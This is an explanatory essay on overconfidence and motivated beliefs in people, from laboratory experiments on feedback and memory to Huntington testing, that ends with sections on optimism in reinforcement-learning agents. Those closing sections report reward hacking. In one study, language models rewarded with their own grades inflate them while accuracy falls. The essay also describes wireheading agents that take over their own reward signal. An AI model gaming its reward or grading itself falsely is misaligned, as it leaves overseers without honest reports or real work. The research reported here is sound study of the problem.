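Men and women in the experiment differed in the same way as the two treatment groups. Men rated their chance of being in the top half 11 points higher than women did and chose the gamble in 68% of rounds, against 50% for women, but were no more likely to be in the top half. Men also completed more sliders, but earned about the same on average (€6.95, against €7.10 for women). Sex was not randomly assigned, so other differences between men and women could have contributed to these results.

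Confidence may also affect whether people want to know how good they are. Bénabou and Tirole predict that people who are confident enough to work will avoid information about their ability and that insecure people will seek it. In a 2011 experiment by Möbius and colleagues, people received noisy feedback on an intelligence test. According to Fischer and Sliwka, lower confidence made them more averse to learning their ability. This is the opposite of the prediction, although the theory concerns someone who hears the news and then must decide whether to work. It also fits poorly with the simple example of ego utility, in which a person with a low opinion of herself has nothing to lose by learning more.

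Outside the laboratory, much of the research on overconfident choices concerns chief executives. Malmendier and Tate, whose work Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch summarise, treat an executive as overconfident if he holds options on his own company's shares until they expire when he could have cashed them in earlier. Such executives distort their companies' investments and make mergers that destroy value. Other studies find that overconfident executives are more likely to pursue innovations. These studies show that shareholders bear most of the costs of large decisions. They are less informative about causes, because an executive who keeps his options may differ from others in many ways besides confidence.

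### Performing better

Compte and Postlewaite's model requires confidence to improve performance even when a person chooses the same tasks and works equally hard. A well-known 2007 study by Shin, Bjorklund and Beck seemed to show something close to this. They asked young children to predict how many words they would remember from each of several lists, then tested them. Performance changed more favourably from list to list among the children who overestimated themselves the most.

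In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, Hu, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 30 children aged 6 to 8 and found the same pattern. They concluded that it came from the way the researchers had sorted the children. Suppose two children remember 5 words on average and both predict 8. On the first list, by chance, one remembers 6 and the other 4. The second child's prediction is further from her score, so she goes into the overconfident group. On a later list both remember 5, so she appears to have improved by one word and the other child to have got worse by one, even though neither child's memory has changed.

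This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Dimler explains in *Believing In Yourself* that Hu and colleagues found the same apparent benefit when they simulated children whose confidence had no effect on their memory.

They then ran an experiment with 64 children. According to Dimler, each child wore a headband that displayed her brain waves on a screen. The researchers told a random half of the children that the scan showed an excellent memory and the rest that it showed a poor one. They explained afterwards that this was a cover story. Children who heard that their memory was excellent became more overconfident, but their memory improved no more than the others'. When the researchers sorted the same children by the original method, the apparent advantage of overconfidence reappeared.

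This is the most direct test here of whether unearned confidence improves performance, and it found no benefit. But with only 32 children in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Children playing a memory game in a friendly setting may also not be nervous enough for confidence to calm them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, Hu says the findings don't count against encouragement, and recommends basing it on a child's real effort and progress.

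Greater confidence improved the final rank of Fischer and Sliwka's weaker students, but more study is enough to explain the gain without steadier nerves. These students also spent an extra 12 cents on information, which buys about a quarter of a package. A student who memorised that much could answer roughly 0.7 more questions. Near the middle of the class, that would be worth about 11 percentile places, more than the measured gain of 3.

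To separate the two, an experimenter would have to raise people's confidence after they had finished studying and just before they took the test. The task would also have to be one that anxious people do badly, such as speaking to an audience. Moving sliders and remembering words for a game are poor substitutes. These experiments therefore don't clearly support Compte and Postlewaite's main premise, but they haven't tested it where it's most plausible.

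### How large the benefits would have to be

In the Bonn slider experiment, the average person believed that 49% of her sliders were correct when 18% were. We can put this error into each model. The table shows how strong each benefit would have to be for this belief to be the best one for her, assuming that the costs of working are evenly spread, as in the example task.

| Model | What the error would require | For comparison |
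|---|---|---|
| Weak will | A β of 0.36 | Cheung and colleagues' estimates are 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards |
| Nerves | A chance of success that rises by 0.63 points for each point of confidence | The lawyer who did best by believing 0.75 gained 0.3 points |
| Anticipation | A weight on anticipation of 0.39 | Nobody observes this weight directly |

Weak will can't explain an error this large at any plausible β, and nerves would have to affect slider-pushing about twice as strongly as they affected the lawyer. Anticipation is harder to rule out, but these people waited less than an hour for their results. A simpler explanation is that they misjudged the sliders. A slider counted as correct only if it was within half a point of the middle of a 100-point scale, and people had to judge that by eye, so they could easily think a slider was in the right place when it was slightly off.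 People often overestimate themselves on hard tasks, whether or not it benefits them.

Large errors like this are therefore poor evidence that overconfidence is useful. If the benefits are real but small, the best amount of overconfidence is small too. Suppose a person with accurate beliefs has a 50% chance of success, and going from no confidence to complete confidence would add 5 percentage points. In Compte and Postlewaite's model, her best belief is then about 53%. An experiment with 64 children would almost certainly miss a 5-point effect, and few people would notice that someone who says 53% should have said 50%.

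## Do people bend beliefs that serve them?

The slider and puzzle experiments changed how confident people were and then recorded what they did. All three theories also require an effect in the other direction, in which people drift towards a favourable belief because it is useful or pleasant, perhaps by giving good news about themselves more weight than bad news or by forgetting the bad news sooner. Economists call a belief motivated if it depends on the benefit of holding it as well as on the evidence.

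People who judge sliders by eye can overrate themselves without wanting to, so an overestimate alone doesn't prove a motive. Researchers therefore look for errors that change with what a person would like to be true, or with what she stands to gain from being right.

### Good news and bad news

Suppose a person thinks she has an even chance of being in the top half on an intelligence test. She then gets a hint about her result that is right three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, a good hint triples her odds and a bad one cuts them to a third. The last column of the table shows someone who only doubles her odds after a good hint and divides them by 1.5 after a bad one.

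| Hints received | Belief by Bayes' rule | Belief of the biased person |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| One bad | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One good and one bad | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Two good and two bad | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The biased person reacts too little to both good and bad hints, and less to the bad ones. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) reports both errors in experiments on beliefs about ability. The errors were much smaller in a control experiment where the information had no bearing on anyone's self-image. So a good part of the bias comes from people's wish to think well of themselves, and the rest looks like ordinary difficulty reasoning about probabilities.

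Suppose the biased person is in the bottom half, so three out of four hints are bad. Someone who follows Bayes' rule will typically need about 4 hints to lower her belief that she is in the top half from 0.5 to 0.1, and the biased person will need about 17. To stay at 0.5 indefinitely, she would have to let one good hint cancel three bad ones. Biased updating of this size can therefore explain why a newcomer overrates herself, but it is a poor explanation for overconfidence in someone who has had the same feedback for years.

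Möbius and colleagues also tested whether people see through their own bias. They experimentally changed people's beliefs and observed who then chose to enter a competition. The change in belief affected the decision about equally for people with strong and weak biases. Someone who knew she favoured good news should have trusted her opinion less and acted on it less. They conclude that people can't "undo" the bias when they have to decide. Compte and Postlewaite assume the same about the lawyer, and the finding counts against the fully self-aware person in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

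Other experiments cast doubt on whether the bias exists. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared how people handled news about themselves, their money and things that didn't matter to them. He found no sign that caring about the news made people treat good and bad news differently. Barron's *Belief updating* looked at purely financial news and also found no bias towards good news. On average, people updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, although individuals differed a great deal. According to VfS's *Award of the Schmölders Foundation 2022* (2022), a prize notice from the German economists' association, some economists have even found that people overweight bad news about themselves.

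*Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (Drobner, 2020) reports an experiment that may explain why studies disagree. It varied whether people expected to learn the truth about their performance. Those who thought they would never learn it updated their beliefs optimistically, while those who expected to learn it immediately updated neutrally. A flattering belief provides little comfort or motivation if it will be corrected within minutes. If this is right, studies of the same bias could reach opposite results just because participants in some of them were told their scores at the end.

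Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021) found that biases in processing information were, if anything, more pronounced when there was a market. One might have expected a market to correct such errors, since people who believe what they like would lose money to people who don't.

A common way of measuring these beliefs can also make a population look overconfident when it isn't. People choose between a bet on their own result and a lottery with known odds, and the experimenter infers each person's belief from the odds at which she switches from one to the other. But some people enjoy betting on themselves and will do so even when the lottery is slightly better, so the method overstates their beliefs. This bias is less likely to explain why beliefs move more after good news than after bad, unless the taste for betting on oneself also changes with the news.

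### Bad news that fades

In Bénabou and Tirole's account of self-deception, a person learns bad news and later forgets it. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tested this by varying how long people had to forget. Participants estimated their rank in a group of ten and received feedback that depended partly on chance, so two people with the same rank could get different news. Some estimated their rank again straight away, and others a month later.

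The people who answered immediately raised their estimates after good news and lowered them after bad news. A month later, good news still raised estimates, but the effect of bad news had faded. Zimmermann also found that people recalled good feedback better than bad.

This is the closest match to the model in any of these experiments. People who lack the skill to interpret bad news would have misread it at once, and people with ordinary bad memories would have forgotten the good news too. Rewards for accurate beliefs weakened the pattern, as one would also expect if people forget because forgetting suits them. The experiment doesn't show how the rewards did this, though. If a reward promised in advance works, people may be taking more care to remember. The memory must still have been there if a reward works when it is offered only at the time people are asked, which would mean they had not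 been recalling it.

Conlon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that people's beliefs can look motivated even when they aren't trying to deceive themselves. Thinking about a memory makes it easier to recall later, so someone who dwells on a good result because it is pleasant, and avoids thinking about a bad one, will later remember mostly good results. People may linger over praise in Bénabou and Tirole's account too, but the two accounts differ on whether people would do it more when confidence is more useful, for example before a hard task that needs willpower. Zimmermann's experiment didn't vary how useful confidence was.

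Selective memory may be easier to correct than a fixed high opinion of oneself. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the two lead to the same behaviour as long as the feedback stays the same, but that someone with selective memory will respond if the feedback changes. For example, if a teacher criticises one thing and praises another, the student will recall the occasion, including the criticism, more often than if the teacher had only criticised.

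### Managers who misremember their results

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with large rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. The managers made overconfident predictions about their next result and remembered their past results as better than they were, even though the rewards and feedback should have made such errors very unlikely. Those who remembered their past results more favorably also made more overconfident predictions.

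Benoît and Dubra's objection, that people who rate themselves highly may have good private reasons, is weaker here. In an early abstract of *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Raymond, Huffman and Shvets (2017) compared each manager's predictions with those of a Bayesian model that efficiently used the managers' past results. They rejected, with a high level of confidence, the hypothesis that the managers predicted this way.

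The managers' errors didn't average to zero, so they can't have been fully allowing for their own forgetfulness. They look more like the lawyer, or like people with self-awareness below 1. They may still have had a motive to forget, since someone can have good reason to lose a memory and also be unaware that she has lost it.

Overconfidence could also cause the false memories. A manager who is sure of his talent but only vaguely remembers how he did in the spring may guess that he did well. To show that memory affects prediction, a researcher would have to change what managers remember, for instance by reminding a random half of them of their record just before they predict.

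Investors show a similar pattern. In three experiments, Bauer (2024) found that people remember too many of their gains and too few of their losses, and that this affects what they believe and how they invest. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Gödker, Jiao and Smeets that found much the same. An investment's past return depends only partly on skill, so these people may have been protecting their mood as much as their opinion of themselves.

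In *Motivated False Memory*, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) ran a large experiment on forgotten memories and invented ones, which Bénabou and Tirole's model rules out. They distinguish between forgetting a failure (positive amnesia), remembering a failure as a success (positive delusion) and remembering a success that never happened (positive confabulation). All three errors tended to favour the person making them.

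Chew and colleagues also found that people with more present bias were more likely to remember failures as successes and to invent successes, but positive amnesia was not related to present bias. The lack of a relationship with amnesia was unexpected because forgetting is the remedy for weak willpower in Bénabou and Tirole's model. In Chew and colleagues' own model, false memories raise a later self's confidence but selective forgetting doesn't. A false memory might work better because someone who recalls answering a question correctly has evidence of her ability, which she wouldn't get from forgetting her answer.

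The finding supports the general idea that weak will creates a demand for confidence, while casting doubt on the mechanism Bénabou and Tirole chose. But it is a correlation, and Chew and colleagues didn't make anyone more impatient, so another trait, such as carelessness, might produce both impatient choices and false memories.

### A test that few people take

Huntington disease is a hereditary disorder of the nervous system that reduces healthy life expectancy to about age 50. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A cheap, quick genetic test can tell people for certain whether they carry the disease, but fewer than 10% of those at risk take it before symptoms appear. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied what untested people at risk believe and do.

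Untested people greatly underestimated their chances of having the disease, according to a summary by the NBER (2012), the research bureau that circulated the paper. They also made important decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have it, whereas people who knew they had it behaved differently. People at higher risk were more likely to take the test.

Oster and colleagues suggest that Brunnermeier and Parker's model can reconcile these facts. People in that model never refuse free information out of fear, but they may refuse it because they feel sure of the answer. Suppose that planning for a long life is worth 1 to a woman if she is healthy and −1.1 if she will fall ill, while planning for illness is worth 0 either way. The test lets her choose the right plan, but the bother of taking it is worth −0.03. Anticipation and outcome count equally. If she skips the test and feels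 certain that she is healthy, she looks forward to 1 and gets 1 − 2.1r on average, where r is her true risk. If she takes it, she expects and gets 1 − r on average, less the 0.03.

| True risk (r) | Well-being if untested and certain of health | Well-being if tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.738 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.213 | 0.22 |

In this example she is better off skipping the test unless her risk is above 0.6, which fits the higher testing rates among people at higher risk. Someone with accurate beliefs and a risk of 0.5 would gain 0.47 from the test and would take it.

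If the weight on anticipation in this example were one third instead of one half, she would take the test at any risk above 0.075, and if it were two thirds, she would never take it. With a suitable weight, the model can fit almost any rate of testing, and nobody observes the weight.

The explanation also works only if she is nearly certain. If she admitted to a risk of 0.2, the test would seem worth 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, far more than the bother of taking it. So if people who admit to a substantial risk still avoid the test, fear of the result is a better explanation. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker, who prefers to get news late, would avoid it, as would someone protecting a good opinion of herself.

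The higher testing rates also fit Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that people with poor prospects will be keener to know, but Möbius and colleagues' earlier experiment on intelligence tests suggested the opposite. A person who probably has Huntington disease can use a test result to plan a career, a family and a retirement, whereas a person who probably did badly on a laboratory test can do nothing with the news except feel worse. People at high risk may also have noticed early signs of the disease, which would give them a practical reason to find out.

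Oster and colleagues couldn't assign people to take the test, so those who took it may have been less optimistic to begin with. But the stakes are far larger than in a laboratory experiment, and confidence can't change which gene a person inherited.

### Hoping that the shock won't come

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that induced anxiety in 1,714 participants. They had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. For example, a participant might have to say whether stripes lean left or right, when a left lean may bring a shock. The shock depends on the stripes and not on the answer, so nobody can avoid it by saying "right".

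People were less likely to correctly identify a pattern that could hurt them. A general loss of concentration from fear would not by itself explain this, because it would affect the harmless patterns as well. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to make out. This agrees with Caplin and Leahy's assumption that evidence limits wishful thinking, because it is harder to fool oneself about stripes that clearly lean left.

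When the patterns could bring a gain instead of a loss, the bias disappeared. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important driver of wishful thinking. This result fits poorly with the theory of optimal expectations, which treats hoping for a prize and hoping to escape a loss as the same thing. The woman with the lottery ticket may illustrate the theory less well than the patient awaiting a diagnosis. Barron's null result also concerned money, but Mayraz's experiment did find wishful thinking about payoffs, so the evidence on gains is divided.

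### Paying people to be accurate

A reward for accuracy makes mistakes more costly, so in Brunnermeier and Parker's model it should reduce the bias, and we can work out by how much. Suppose a person wins 1 if an event with a true chance of 0.5 happens, and has no way to influence it. She also states a probability and receives a reward of a, less a times the squared error (the Brier score) of her forecast. With a weight on anticipation of 0.2, her best belief is

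p = 0.5 + 1/(6a).

She should believe 0.667 if the accuracy reward is as large as the prize, 0.583 if it is twice as large, and 0.533 if it is five times as large. Doubling both the prize and the reward would not change her belief. Doubling only the reward halves her optimism, but no increase in the reward removes it entirely.

In a rival theory by Bracha and Brown, the mental effort of believing something at odds with the facts limits how far a person bends her beliefs. A reward for accuracy needn't make her more realistic, because if she is certain that she will win the prize, she also feels certain of collecting the whole accuracy reward.

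Coutts (2015), in *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, designed an experiment to separate the two theories by varying both the prizes and the payments for accuracy. The published version, Coutts (2019), uses a common procedure for measuring beliefs, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A person states the chance of an event, and a computer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below her stated chance, she wins a prize if the event happens. If it is above, she wins the prize with a probability equal to the number. This has the same structure as the example task, with the drawn number as the cost, because betting on the event means giving up a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. An optimist can look forward to a higher chance of winning, so the procedure itself gives her a reason to distort her belief.

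Coutts designed the experiment so that the direction of the distortion would depend on which kind of cost mattered more. Compared with beliefs under a procedure that gave no such reason for distortion, beliefs moved in the direction expected if psychological costs mattered more. This is evidence against the limit on optimism in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, but not against their idea, shared by Bracha and Brown, that people enjoy optimism.

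The other studies suggest that rewards help in some circumstances. Zimmermann's participants held more accurate beliefs when they had an incentive to. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, higher rewards reduced wishful thinking only when people could see the pattern more clearly by making an effort. Rewards seem to make people look harder or search their memories, and the additional evidence then corrects their beliefs. If there is no more evidence to find, their wishful thinking continues. The prediction that bias shrinks as accuracy becomes more valuable is therefore only partly right, and it is likely to fail for questions like the risk of an accident next year, where extra thought adds little.

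### Telling motivation from anticipation

Most of these results can't show whether people bend their beliefs to motivate themselves or to enjoy looking forward to something. A manager who remembers a bad year as a good one may both work harder and look forward to his bonus. The same is true of the people who overweighted good hints and those for whom bad news faded within a month. Drobner's result doesn't settle the question either, because a false belief serves neither purpose well when people expect to learn the truth within minutes. Rewards for accuracy don't settle it because they penalize a false belief whatever its purpose.

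The electric shock experiment comes closest to isolating anticipation. Participants had no later task that needed willpower, and staying calm couldn't change the pattern, so optimism could benefit them only by making them less afraid. The Huntington study is slightly less clear, even though optimism can't affect the disease. A weak-willed young person at risk may need more hope than the facts justify to finish a degree that will benefit her only if she stays healthy. Her decision to plan for a long life would look the same whether her optimism strengthened her willpower or eased her fear.

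The best evidence that people bend beliefs to motivate themselves is the link Chew and colleagues found between present bias and remembering successes that never happened. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory gives no reason for impatient people to do this more. The evidence would be stronger if people also stopped inventing successes when they could commit themselves in advance. A test proposed by Bénabou and Tirole would be more decisive still, and it could be added to Zimmermann's experiment. Half of the participants would expect a task in which ability makes effort more productive, and the other half would expect an exam that able people can pass without studying. If people forget bad news to stay motivated, it should fade from memory in the first group but not in the second.

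## Optimism in learning and planning algorithms

People can't choose how impatient they are, how nervous they get or whether they enjoy looking forward to things, so a false belief may be their only remedy. The designer of an artificial agent can often fix the fault directly. Most of the agents below use reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to maximize its total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Would a designer ever want such an agent to be overconfident?

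### An agent without present bias

The standard agent discounts exponentially, applying only the ordinary discount factor, δ, for each step of delay. Its β is therefore 1, so Bénabou and Tirole's ideal belief, ρ/β, equals the true value, ρ.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which ways of discounting avoid time inconsistency. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent gives at date k to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each date k, there is a constant a such that

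d(k, t) = a × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

As time passes, the weights on the remaining dates may all grow or shrink together, but their ratios must stay the same. If the ratio between two dates changed, the agent would reverse its preference between some pair of rewards at those dates.

Present bias fails this test. At date 1, a person with present bias gives dates 2 and 3 the weights βδ and βδ², so a reward at date 3 counts δ times as much as one at date 2. At date 2 the weights are 1 and βδ, so the date-3 reward counts only βδ times as much. The two ratios are equal only if β is 1.

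Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only consistent method if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is. Other consistent methods let the weights change with the agent's age. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones is consistent because the date doesn't move. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another such method, in which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

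An agent that always looks two steps ahead is inconsistent and may never collect a reward. Suppose it can take a single prize worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. On the first step it plans to wait and take 2/3. On the second it sees that it can get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again, and it never takes the prize. At the start, an agent that discounts exponentially with a δ of 0.9 values taking the prize on each of the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to take it on the third step and does.

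Unwarranted pessimism about waiting could solve the two-step agent's problem. If the agent wrongly believed that the prize had a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, on the third step it would compare 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 later, and take the prize. But a designer who could give the agent this belief could also change its weights, which would solve the problem without a false belief.

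Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows its weights will change and treats its future selves as other players in a game, much like Self 0 and Self 1. Suppose it can take 4 now, or take 1 now and leave its next self to choose between 3 at the second date, and 1 at the second date followed by 3 at the third. It now gives the three dates weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it prefers the sequence 1, 1, 3, which is worth 9. But at the second date it will give the last two dates weights of 3 and 1 and take the 3 immediately. Taking 1 and then 3 is worth only 5 to it now, so it takes the 4, which is worth 8.

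Lattimore and Hutter prove that the selves always have a plan that none of them wants to abandon, but they may have several. The two-step agent has two such plans, which earn it 1/2 and 2/3. They see this as another reason to use consistent weights. Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

### When the agent looks less far ahead than its designer

A consistent agent can still care less about the future than its designer does. Designers often shorten an agent's horizon because planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. Suppose the designer uses a δ of 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9. In the table, the agent incurs the cost of the example task now and receives the prize after a delay. The true chance of success is 0.5, and the last column gives the belief that would make the agent try the tasks the designer wants.

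| Steps until the prize | Designer wants it to try costs up to | Accurate agent tries costs up to | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.450 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.295 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.452 | 0.174 | 1.30 (impossible) |

One inflated belief offsets present bias at every delay, because β shrinks all future payoffs in the same proportion. An agent with a short horizon needs a different error for each delay, and for long delays no error is large enough. Lengthening the horizon corrects all the choices at once.

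But a longer horizon isn't always better. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that plan with a model of their environment estimated from limited experience. If such an agent considers only its immediate reward, errors about where its actions lead can't affect its choice. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, more plans could look best under some model, so chance errors in the data are more likely to make a bad plan look good. This is overfitting, as when a statistician fits a complicated curve to a few points.

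Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss that has two parts. One comes from neglecting the distant future and shrinks as the agent's δ approaches the designer's. The other comes from the faulty model and grows with the agent's δ but shrinks with more data. They then generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations, two actions and a designer's δ of 0.99. When the agent learned from 5 to 50 short runs of experience, the best δ for planning averaged less than about 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

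So a short horizon can be a second-best remedy for a poor model. If the designer inflated the agent's beliefs to make up for the short horizon, the agent would again pursue distant payoffs it can't yet predict. It is better to choose the horizon to suit the data. Jiang and colleagues did this by testing candidate horizons on held-out data, and got close to the best fixed horizon at each amount of data. They warn that this test can be biased when there is little data to hold out.

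### Optimism that helps an agent learn

Confidence makes Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer perform better because it calms him. A program that carries out an action the same way whatever its estimate of success gets no such benefit, but optimism can help it by leading it to try options it has little data on.

The standard illustration is a row of gambling machines that pay different amounts on average. A player who doesn't know the averages has to divide her plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. If she always plays the one with the best record, a few unlucky results on the best machine can lead her to abandon it for good.

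Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule for this problem called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". It tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of tries so far and n is the number of tries of that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an option's own tries accumulate and grows slowly while the agent is trying other things, so the agent never abandons an option completely. The principle is known as optimism under uncertainty. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credits the rule to Agrawal's work of 1995.

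Suppose an agent has made 12 tries, ten of a familiar option and two of a newer one.

| Option | Tries | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Newer | 2 | 0.4 | 1.58 | 1.98 |

The agent picks the newer option even though its average is lower. If that option keeps yielding 0.4, the agent will try it six more times and then return to the familiar one. If its true average is 0.7, the agent will find out. An agent that chose by average alone would stay with the familiar option and could lose 0.2 on every try.

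The agent's inflated scores don't make it overconfident about rewards, because it uses them only to rank the options and still records the average rewards as 0.5 and 0.4. A score of 1.98 can't be a forecast, since rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1. In the example task, an agent that took its score of 1.20 as its chance of success would try everything and earn nothing. Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer would like to remember his record optimistically in court and have an accurate belief when choosing cases. UCB1 also keeps two numbers, but it chooses with the inflated one. UCB1's bonus shrinks relative to the evidence as the agent learns, while the lawyer's bias lasts as long as he goes on dismissing losses.

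Auer and colleagues prove a limit on how often this optimism leads to the wrong choice. If an option's average is lower than the best one's by Δ, then over N tries UCB1 picks it on average no more than

8 ln N / Δ² + 4.3

times. With two options and a Δ of 0.1, that is about 9% of the first 100,000 tries and 1% of the first million.

An algorithm can also get the information without optimism. Auer and colleagues tested a rule that usually picks the option with the best average and sometimes picks one at random, less often as time goes on. This rule almost always did best when they tuned it well, but it did much worse when they tuned it badly. An agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the optimistic bonus or the random picks, since it could calculate what the information from another try was worth, but the bonus is a substitute that takes much less computation.

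### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

A designer can compensate for other limits in the same way, by changing the agent's reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compared agents given the designer's own reward with agents given a different one, and judged both by the designer's goal.

In most of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird searches a small grid for worms, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. In one version, the bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird hadn't done recently in the same place, then searched for the best balance between this reward and the one for eating. The best balance gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating. In two other versions, the bird misunderstands part of the grid, either a dark room where it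 can't tell its position or a fan that blows it away from the worm. For these, they added a penalty for entering places that the bird's model predicted badly and a small reward for untested actions.

| The bird's limit | Worms per step with the designer's reward | With the best altered reward | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see distant worms | 0.00001 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Gets lost in the dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
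| Misjudges the fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The benchmark in the top row is an agent that remembers where it has looked since its last meal. In the other rows, the benchmark is the best agent that avoids the difficult area. In the top row, the bird with the designer's reward did far worse than a bird that moved at random, which ate 0.006 worms per step.

The dark room shows how this remedy differs from overconfidence. The bird's model predicted that if it went in on one side it would sometimes come out on the other, so it kept going in and coming out where it started. This persistent optimistic error did only harm. The altered reward gave the bird a reason to take the long way round, so the error no longer mattered, even though the model was still wrong.

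The benefit of altering the reward depends on how limited the agent is. When Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, the altered reward helped at intermediate depths but made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. They conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from its designer's goal. A designer must also find the right reward, and Sorg and colleagues did this by simulating many candidates. In a follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is operating.

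### Agents rewarded for their own forecasts

A standard reinforcement-learning agent uses forecasts to choose actions, but its reward depends on what happens, not on how high the forecast was. In Brunnermeier and Parker's terms, its weight on anticipation, w, is 0, so accurate beliefs are best.

A designer could change this by rewarding the agent partly for what it predicts, which would make it as optimistic as the person in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. But the designer doesn't share in the agent's anticipation and receives only the earnings, which optimism lowers. So anticipation gives a designer no reason to want an overconfident agent, though a badly chosen reward could produce one by accident.

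Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, test an extreme case in which a model's whole reward is the grade it gives itself. They first prove that such a model always does best by giving itself the top grade. If honest work earns at most r < 1 per step, a model that awards itself 1 gets at least 1 − r more per step, however bad its answer and however much it discounts the future.

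They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Some models received the true score as their reward, some also graded themselves without affecting the reward, and the rest received their own grade as the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it was rewarded with its own grade, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when it was rewarded with the true score.

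The models' average grades for their own summaries were about 0.92 above accuracy when the grades determined the reward and about 0.55 above it when they didn't, so rewarding the grade added 0.37. The remaining 0.55 must have another source, perhaps the human text that the models learned from. Some of it may not be overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score if it uses different words. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. Self-grading didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades.

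### The delusion box

An agent might also find a way to control its reward that its designer never intended. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau represent this with an imaginary "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes. They consider four kinds of ideal agent.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
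|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations in which it has reached its goal | Produces those observations itself, if that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Avoids relying on it, since it learns nothing from its own inventions |

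The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be its probability that it does, and r the average reward it expects without using it. If it uses the box, it expects more than P. If it doesn't, it expects less than Pr + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box it can't get more than 1. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r).

That probability is two thirds when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs a higher probability to be convinced.

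Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. The reward-seeking agent has no false belief, since it forecasts a reward of 1 and gets it, though its behaviour resembles an extreme form of Brunnermeier and Parker's optimism. An optimistic person is worse off because of her error when the real outcome arrives, and this limits how optimistic she should be. The box removes that limit because the real outcome no longer affects the agent's reward.

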